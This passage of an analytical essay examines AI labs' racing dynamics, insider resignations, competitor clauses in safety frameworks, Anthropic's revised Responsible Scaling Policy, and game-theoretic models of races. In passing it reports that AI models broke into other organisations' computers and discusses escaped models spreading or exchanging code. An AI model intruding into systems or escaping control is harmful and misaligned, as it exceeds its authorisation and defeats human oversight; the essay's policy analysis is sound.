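Politicians responded quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the debate behind one bill. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, which Coxon described to ABC News as "a substantial step".

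It is harder to say how much of this Coxon caused. Sanders was already drafting his bill, and Amodei had signed a staff statement in July asking for tools to slow AI development. People were already alarmed because Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that summer that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. paddo also notes that Amodei did not accept Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities. Coxon may have brought the essay forward or made it bolder, but it is no easier to establish what would have happened without a resignation than without a research paper.

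### The charge of lying

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author called Gabe made the strongest accusation against people who withhold their views for tactical reasons. They described people who privately thought that all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but publicly supported milder policies so that politicians and labs would take them seriously. Some wanted to keep their ties with labs so they could pressure them. Leahy and Gabe said that hiding a belief is lying when you know others will be misled.

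Leahy and Gabe's practical complaint was that each person who stays quiet makes it harder for others to speak. People had repeatedly told them that they were in a small minority, and that most safety experts thought AI companies could continue under suitable policies. If the experts who privately agreed with them had said so publicly, politicians might have seen stopping as a mainstream position. The engineer therefore has another harm to weigh, because her silence leads colleagues who might have joined her to conclude that they are alone.

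A commenter objected that hiding an opinion is misleading but is not what most people call lying. You can also support a second-best policy honestly. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't hide that they prefer $20. One participant in the published conversation *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* agreed that hidden beliefs make honesty harder for others, but thought words like "lying" and "cowardice" were wrong. She had become more sympathetic to people who work with governments after moving to Washington.

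Another critic thought Leahy was using the wrong counterfactual. He argued that without OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, companies such as Meta and NVIDIA would lead the field, and their chief executives might dismiss the danger as science fiction. He said campaigners like Leahy found it much easier to get a hearing because the actual leaders had publicly acknowledged the risk.

Someone replied that Leahy's complaint was about how people at the existing labs behave, so the right comparison is with the same people speaking plainly. The critic answered that Leahy had also wished the companies did not exist. Both comparisons are legitimate, but for different decisions. To judge whether founding Anthropic was a mistake, you have to imagine the industry without it. The engineer already works at a lab that will exist whatever she says, so she should compare staying silent with speaking up. The good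 that lab leaders have done by admitting the risk is, if anything, a reason to expect more good from greater candour.

### Speaking together

Outsiders can't easily tell whether an insider's silence is doing any good. An employee who argues every week for better tests looks the same to the public as one who has given up. If a lab improves a policy, several people may believe they were responsible, and confidentiality prevents anyone from comparing their accounts. Even an honest employee may be a poor judge of her own influence, because she has a salary and friendships to protect. She could keep a dated list of what she asked for and what the lab did, and show as much of it as confidentiality allows to someone who has no stake in her staying.

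Speaking out is less risky in a joint statement. Suppose the engineer and 99 colleagues make the same complaint, and the lab can spare only five of them. If each is equally likely to be fired, her chance of losing the job falls from 50 to 5 per cent, and her expected loss from 3 units to 0.3. The complaint is also harder to dismiss as one person's grudge.

Anonymity can further reduce the risk of speaking out. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied the list of signatories to the July 2026 staff statement when 267 of the first 1,134 were anonymous. Staff at the biggest labs were hardly defying their leaders by signing, since Amodei signed by name and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The anonymous signatories may still have feared publicity or a future employer's reaction.

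John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to help establish common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people at labs in China and the United States saw that the others also wanted to slow down. Such common knowledge would remedy the isolation that Leahy and Gabe described, and people can help create it without giving up their jobs.

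But statements that require little sacrifice are also less persuasive. Coxon signed the July statement under his own name, along with hundreds of colleagues. He drew far more attention six weeks later by resigning, which was a costlier signal in the terms of Toner's paper.

Anonymity also protects people who share a widespread opinion better than people who know a particular fact. If only five employees know that the lab cut the safety test short, the lab will soon work out who told a journalist. The engineer could approach the other four before deciding, since the lab would find it harder to dismiss all five than just her.

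## How company safety policies came to depend on rivals

If the engineer complains that the lab cut a safety test short, her manager may reply that a rival has already released a similar model after even less testing. He would be making the no-difference claim on behalf of the whole company. Several AI companies have put a version of that claim into their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards such a model would need. A competitor clause makes those safeguards depend on what rivals do.

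*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the London-based Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks as of October 2025. At least six of the frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred openly or by implication to risk relative to competitors.

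### What a company compares its model with

Competitor clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline. Companies find total, or absolute, risk hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. They can more easily estimate marginal risk by giving two groups of volunteers the same task, letting only one group use the model, and comparing the results.

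The size of the marginal risk depends on the baseline. Suppose 5 per cent of people with some training in biology could plan a certain attack using only books and a search engine. The figure rises to 8 per cent with the best AI model of 2023, 18 per cent with a company's previous model, 20 per cent with a rival's current model and 21 per cent with the company's new model. The new model then adds 16 percentage points compared with no AI, 13 compared with the best model of 2023, 3 compared with the company's previous model and 1 compared with the rival's. If the company reports only the last figure, its report is accurate but omits that about four times as many of these people could plan the attack with the new model as without AI.

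Each of these baselines has its uses. Britain's AI Security Institute compared an upgraded Claude model with its predecessor in 2024, which is sensible if a tester wants to know what has changed. Transport regulators in Europe require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. Unlike that rule, which sets a minimum for newcomers, a competitor clause lets a company lower its own standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The nearest precedent they found is in biology, where one more laboratory working on a widely studied virus may add little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

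### How the clauses spread

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy mentioned rivals only in the case of an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. If AI could help stop that actor, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments.

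In October 2024 Anthropic made the exception much wider. It now applied if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Previously, the rival had to be a bad actor on the verge of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic reasoned that lowering its own safeguards in this situation would add only a "small" amount of risk. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and urge the US government to regulate.

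OpenAI's first framework had no clause about competitors, but its second, published in April 2025, lets the company lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a highly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to show that they are.

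Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that it might adopt its own safety protocols only if other organisations adopted similar ones. It deleted that line in September but kept a provision allowing it to reduce security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in the same month that Google DeepMind published its clause. Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon considers whether a model helps people more than public research or existing tools do, but those tools may or may not include other companies' models.

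Meta goes furthest, because its definition of danger includes the comparison with rivals. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". If two companies' models could each enable the same attack, the attack does not depend on either one, so on a literal reading neither is critical. This is again the problem of overdetermined harm, and Meta doesn't explain how it would apply the definition here.

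### What a company has to establish

Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons for their clauses. They argued that a company's safeguards do less good if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues break this reasoning into three steps and point out that none of the frameworks explains how a company would carry them out.

A company must first establish that the rival's model is dangerous. Companies struggle to do this even with their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could not yet tell whether the model had passed the relevant threshold. To judge a rival's model, a company may have only the rival's own announcements, in which the rival can exaggerate the model's abilities or report tests that are not comparable. Companies do sometimes test one another's models, which helps.

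The company must then establish that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards. Rivals keep some safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons, and others are hard to detect from the finished model's behavior. Two companies may also use different methods that work equally well. Since companies have no rigorous way to measure how well their own safeguards work, they are unlikely to judge a competitor's accurately.

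Finally, the company must show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. If a company is 80 per cent sure of each step and its errors are independent, it is only 51 per cent sure of all three. The errors may also be biased, because a company that wants to save time and money has a reason to overestimate its rival's model and underestimate its rival's safeguards.

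### When the total risk stays the same

For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions. People who want to do harm must know about the rival's less protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, since models with different strengths can be more dangerous in combination.

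Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. The rival's safeguards stop half of those who try, and the lab's safeguards stop 95 per cent. If all 100 use the rival's model, 50 get help, whatever the lab does. But suppose 40 of them use only the lab's model, because they have never heard of the rival's. Then 30 people get help from the rival and 2 from the lab, a total of 32. If the lab weakens its safeguards so that they stop only 60 per cent, 16 people get help from the lab and the total rises to 46. The lab has helped 14 more attackers even though its safeguards are still stronger than its rival's.

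The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, every user is at risk, and a rival's equally bad chatbot doesn't protect them. Loss of control is similar, because each poorly controlled model creates another small chance of an escape. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might make one another more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

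The comparison with open models works best for theft, because a thief who can already download an equally capable model gains little by stealing the lab's. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers appears to allow this comparison when a company decides how well to protect its own models, but it is less clear whether the code allows it for other safeguards. Open models are also a more stable baseline than closed ones, because nobody can recall them. A closed rival might fix its safeguards soon after a company lowered its own to match, and that company would then have the weaker safeguards.

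### How standards erode

Williams and colleagues think the clauses could weaken safety across the industry even if every company made these judgements perfectly. This could happen suddenly if one company abandoned a safeguard and the others dropped theirs to avoid falling behind, which would let the least responsible company set the standard for everyone.

The risk could also rise gradually. Suppose a company will release a model only if it raises the chance of an attack by no more than 25 per cent compared with the best model already available, and each new model raises it by 10 per cent. Every model passes, because the baseline rises with each release. If the baseline were fixed in 2023, the third model would fail, because the chance would by then be 33 per cent higher. After ten models, the chance is 2.6 times as high as it was in 2023, though no company has reported an increase above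 10 per cent.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this kind of build-up. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used. It recommended that they state their baseline clearly and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

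A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because it may lead a company to hold back a model when rivals' models have already done most of the damage and holding back achieves little. Governments need the fixed baseline to judge whether AI as a whole has become too dangerous, while a company needs the moving one to estimate what its own release would change. If a company published both figures, it could not use a small marginal risk to distract from a large total risk.

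### Objections to using marginal risk at all

The three-developer example came out of an online argument started by a critic who wanted companies to stop justifying risks in this way. The critic imagined a laboratory so careless that it has a 1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic each month, and argued that its managers' conduct would be no more acceptable if they learned that another laboratory was just as careless.

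Someone replied that people who build AI for safety reasons claim that they are improving the odds, not that the risk they add is small. The critic answered that the target was marginal risk as an official standard, rather than anyone's personal reasons for working on AI. The 2024 and 2025 clauses fit that description. In them, Anthropic and OpenAI claimed only that weaker safeguards would make the world little more dangerous, not that they would make it safer.

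The critic also argued that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so each is responsible for at least a tenth of the total risk, and that if the total is unacceptable, a tenth of it probably is too. Another participant responded with the three-developer calculation, in which the last developer adds only 2.88 percentage points to a risk of about 89 percent. The critic accepted the correction, and both agreed that the calculation ignores that the developers might stop together. Even so, 2.88 percentage points of extinction risk amount to about 230 million expected deaths.

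Another objection was that companies can get around a limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps. A company can split a release that would add too much risk into five that each add an acceptable amount. The increases also add up across companies, so ten companies that each add one percentage point of risk a month together add ten. A limit on the whole industry's yearly increase in risk would prevent this, but somebody would have to divide the allowance among competitors.

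Courts have dealt with similar excuses. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who developed cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that he would have fallen ill without its mine. In some jurisdictions, all five operators would still be liable for failing to protect him. An AI company that recognises a danger, introduces a safeguard and then weakens it because of a rival might be in a worse position, since it could not claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

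### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic could not build the safeguards in time, it would have to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that commitment when it took effect on 24 February.

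Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on every developer and none can get a good result by acting alone. If a careful developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, Anthropic argued, the least careful would set the pace of development, the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might be less safe. This worse-substitute claim, that pausing might do harm, goes further than the 2024 clause, in which Anthropic argued that lowering its safeguards might do little harm.

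Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It gave up the promise because of what it expected rivals to do. The 2024 clause already allowed it to respond if a rival crossed, or was about to cross, a threshold without proper safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the policy. One was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic also said that the federal government had been slow to act on safety, and that a single company might be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards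 in place. The research organisation RAND considers its highest level of security for AI models "currently not possible", and thinks a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought that would undermine the policy's spirit. Its difficulties explain why the old policy might have forced a long pause, but Anthropic needs its claim about rivals to show that such a pause would be bad for the world. The policy's introduction does not name those rivals or estimate how much worse they would be.

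The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, for example. It now lists stronger security against theft by hostile states among its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

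An appendix to the policy sets out how Anthropic's conduct will depend on its competitors. The first two scenarios concern "highly capable" models, which the policy defined as able to bring about, in one year, two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace.

| Scenario | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
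| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed those competitors' protections, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first two are conditional commitments, promises to hold back if nobody else is near or if others hold back too. But they leave a large gap. If one competitor is three months behind Anthropic and has poor safeguards, the appendix does not require Anthropic to delay at all. Anthropic isn't far enough ahead for the first scenario, and the second doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless.

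This gap may be where Anthropic usually finds itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic also admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. Under the old clause, it could relax only if it had reason to think a rival was reckless. It now has to hold back only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind, so the policy no longer favours caution when the situation is unclear.

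Under the third scenario, a rival's better conduct raises Anthropic's standard, which is the opposite of how a competitor clause works. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Amodei encourages the same effect at other companies. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. But under the third scenario, Anthropic promises to match a competitor's safeguard only if doing so would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor.

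Anthropic also promised to be open about its use of marginal risk. If it decides that the industry's total risk is high but continues partly because its own share is small, it must publish what it knows about its rivals' models and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the decision. These rules would make a bad argument easier to spot, but they don't improve Anthropic's information about its rivals.

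### GovAI's mixed verdict

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund wrote that they had first reacted rather negatively, mainly because dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted governments to act. Publishing a report that the risk is too high while defending the release would not have the same effect.

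They became more positive about the policy change after studying it more closely. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and its competitor clause already made the commitment conditional. They reasoned that if Anthropic had kept and honoured the commitment, it might have fallen behind. If it had kept the commitment but used the clause to escape it, it would have had an incentive to argue that its extra risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred an open change of policy to either.

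In their view, the main change was that Anthropic now starts with weaker future safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it started with strict ones and might relax them if competitors did not adopt similar safeguards. Its existing protections stayed in place.

Williams and Freund also welcomed two new kinds of document. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic explains why it thinks it can justify the risks of its models, including some models it uses only internally. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public but non-binding goals, though Anthropic sets those goals and mostly judges its own progress. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness. They also argued that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation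 than it was.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped develop the original idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that one aim was to create "forcing functions", deadlines that would make companies work urgently on safeguards. He came to think that precise promises made years in advance were a mistake, because nobody knew enough to choose them well. The promises also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

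He thinks the situation might be different if there were broad political support for treating AI like nuclear power and slowing it down as much as safety required. Without that support, he fears that asking for too much will backfire. Critics replied that AI company leaders help determine how much support there is. A company that says competition is forcing it to take unacceptable risks could do more to tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable.

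There is some evidence that non-binding goals can still lead companies to do safety work. Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an automated system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October 2026. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and it did not have to pause anything to succeed. A goal that required a costly delay might not have the same effect.

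### Mowshowitz on broken promises

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that if Anthropic was never going to keep its promise, it was right to announce the change openly and early. He still thought the company had broken a promise that people had relied on when deciding whether to support it or work there.

The old policy allowed for revisions, but Anthropic's staff had often spoken as if it were binding. When a critic complained in an online discussion that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who thinks the new policy is better, conceded that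 he and other staff had made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be.

A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* similarly recalled that none of the employees they had spoken to had said Anthropic would follow its policy only if every other company adopted a similar one. If that was the condition, Anthropic could have written it into the policy from the start. Mowshowitz thinks doing so would also have been better strategy, because rivals would have known they had to adopt similar policies if they wanted Anthropic to hold back.

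Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn. He saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and said that if its competitors were all transparently doing the right thing, Anthropic would do as well or better. Mowshowitz objected to calling this a commitment when Anthropic had just shown it would abandon one. He feared that the existence of rivals would become an excuse for going ahead despite almost any risk.

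This is a particular problem for Appendix A, because a conditional commitment can change what rivals do only if they believe it. A competitor considering an expensive safeguard has to trust that Anthropic will match it, and the fate of the previous promise is a reason for doubt.

### Revisions up to December 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) kept the admission that the feared situation had not yet arisen. It also clarified when AI counts as having automated AI research, which is the threshold for calling a model "highly capable". Anthropic would count the threshold as met if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research had doubled the pace of progress.

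In the same revision, Anthropic clarified that it may pause even when Appendix A doesn't require it to. By July, the appendix stated that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. The three scenarios stayed the same. Other changes let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic narrowed access to the fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200.

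*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, in documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The first two scenarios in Appendix A cover models that a company will soon develop as well as those it already has, so Anthropic now has to judge how close and how careful its rivals are. If a rival is close and its safeguards are poor or hard to assess, Anthropic can be past the threshold without having promised to delay.

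On 30 November Amodei revealed that Anthropic had nonetheless put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it better from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues what its developers intend. Lotz reports that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

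Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. It is unclear whether six weeks is long enough to count. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, so it is better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders are willing to do than of what their policy would require. A rival deciding whether to slow down too could not have relied on the delay in advance.

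## Deciding whether to race or to stop

In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Company and government leaders who think the race is dangerous often use this kind of argument to defend racing. They would rather win than leave the lead to someone worse.

### The race against a German bomb

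Many scientists who joined the Manhattan Project feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. One of them was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, who arrived at Los Alamos in early 1944. He was making a worse-substitute claim about a specific rival, and few people would dispute that Hitler would have been a worse owner of the bomb.

By his own account, included in Martin Underwood's 2009 biography *Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat came to doubt that his presence was justified, but he stayed, unhappily, because he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its project long before, so he resigned and went back to England. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, Holdren called him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed.

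Rotblat asked himself why the others had not left. According to Underwood, some wanted to know whether the theoretical predictions were correct. Others thought the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the work should have stopped, but feared that saying so or acting on it would harm their careers.

The argument about Japan was a reason to continue, but unlike the argument about Germany, it didn't depend on a rival bomb. It therefore needed its own evidence about how the war would otherwise end and how many people the bomb would kill. Curiosity and ambition would have kept people at work whatever the justification.

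For a long time, these scientists didn't know that the German programme they were racing against had already stopped. In the earlier formula, the chance that Germany would build a bomb if they didn't had fallen close to zero. Rotblat's departure probably changed little, since the United States tested its first bomb the following July. If many others had left with him, the project might have taken much longer.

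AI companies have better evidence that their rivals are still racing, because the rivals keep releasing models. It is less obvious that those rivals would be worse.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic justified joining

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology on behalf of the world (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December.

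Google bought DeepMind, then the leading AI lab, in 2014. According to Tom's Hardware, Musk wrote in 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, and that its co-founder Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. Musk was worried about who would hold the power, which is a separate question from whether DeepMind would test its systems carefully. DeepMind's founders had some concern about the danger, since they asked Google for an ethics board when they sold the company.

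DeepMind reacted to the new competitor at once. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Altman warning that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI to try to kill it. Cottier estimates that knowing about GPT-3 later sped up both DeepMind and Google by about six months, so if Google was the danger, OpenAI's success made it arrive sooner.

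Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. He had worried about whether to work on AI at all, and concluded that the size of the risk depended on how people built AI. He reasoned that the total risk would be lower with Anthropic than without it, because the company would develop safety methods that others could copy and show that responsible practices could succeed commercially. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

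He admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks the strategy has worked overall for Anthropic, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead to act on its mission. These sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic takes safety seriously, but they don't show how much it has sped up its competitors. Altman hurried to get a chatbot ready in 2022 after hearing rumours about Anthropic's, and ChatGPT then set off a rush at Google and Microsoft. Each company could point to a rival when it entered, and its entry gave the others another rival to point to.

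### The case for outrunning China

The argument also applies to countries. In a paper about two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms that govern it. The paper says democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid squandering it.

That lead looked less secure in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Until then, according to Lawfare, the usual view was that no Chinese company seemed able to match the models of the four leading American companies. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call", and Amodei cited DeepSeek as a reason to further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

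The strength of the argument depends on which danger the United States is trying to avoid. If the danger is that nobody can control very capable AI, an uncontrolled American system could be just as deadly as a Chinese one, and racing makes both more likely. But if companies can make AI obey its owners, it matters a great deal whether the owner is an authoritarian government. Someone who thinks control is difficult and China would abuse it has to weigh both dangers, because racing may leave less time for safety work.

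A lead also gives the leader time to be careful. If Chinese labs are four months behind, American labs could spend up to four months on extra safety work and still finish first. The lead would improve safety only if they used some of that time.

Trailing labs may also progress faster because they can learn from the leader. *America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests that if foreign labs rely heavily on what they learn from public American models, American labs might coordinate among themselves to slow frontier development without losing their lead. Suppose Chinese labs are four months behind and would progress at half speed without new American models to learn from. If American labs stopped for six months, the Chinese labs would make three months' progress and still be a month behind. At full speed, the Chinese labs would make six months' progress and be two months ahead. The essay acknowledges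 that its argument is speculative and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models.

American officials can also negotiate while they compete. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. He has welcomed the White House's decision to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks an agreement could begin with just the two countries. None of this shows that China would accept a slowdown, but a government should find out whether China would refuse one before using that as a reason to race.

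### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs each choose whether to slow down or race. Each cell in the table shows Lab A's payoff first and Lab B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed. Learning that B is willing to slow wouldn't change A's choice, since A would then race to get 4.

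But racing alone might be less attractive than that, because the winner may be rushing out a system that could kill its own staff along with everyone else. The payoffs might then look like this:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each lab now prefers to slow if the other slows, and to race if the other races. With these payoffs, A should slow if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

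In a stag hunt, "they will not stop" can become true because everyone says it. If each lab sees a 60 per cent chance that the other will slow, slowing is worth 2.8 on average and racing 2.6, so both slow. Suppose a year of speeches claiming that no lab can slow alone cuts that estimate to 40 per cent and changes nothing else. Slowing is now worth 2.2 and racing 2.4, so both race, and each takes the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

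Having more labs makes this worse, because a lab can expect a slowdown to fail even if it thinks each rival will probably slow down. For example, if a lab needs all five of its rivals to slow down, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all five will is 33 per cent.

Campaigners add to the pessimism when they want a halt but publicly ask for less, a habit Leahy and Gabe condemned. Other obstacles have nothing to do with expectations. Axios reports that about 40 per cent of the stock market depends on optimism about AI, so a slowdown could cost investors a lot of money.

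In a stag hunt, each lab mainly needs reliable evidence that the others are slowing, while in a prisoner's dilemma it also needs a reason not to cheat, such as a penalty for breaking an agreement. With a penalty of 2, a lab that raced while its rival slowed would get 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping the agreement.

It isn't clear whether the labs are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, and the answer may differ from lab to lab. A lab that says it would slow down if its rivals did is describing a stag hunt, but one that would secretly race anyway is in a prisoner's dilemma, and a single lab like that may be enough to make the rest race. Neither table includes the payoffs to people outside the labs, who would bear most of the harm from an accident. A company may rate winning alone at 4 because it collects the profits but shares the danger with eight billion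 people.

### More racers and better information

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) built a simple model of an AI race in *Racing to the precipice*. Each team gets its level of skill by luck and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A winner who chose 0.7 would have a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

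The teams also dislike losing to one another, and the researchers call the strength of this dislike enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as there is no disaster. At 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose skill ranges from 0 to 1 and enmity is at its maximum. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 1 divided by the number of teams. If they all know everyone's skill, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second-best team, since with any more caution it could lose. The risks are then as follows:

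| Number of teams | Risk if nobody's skill is known | Average risk if everyone's skill is known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

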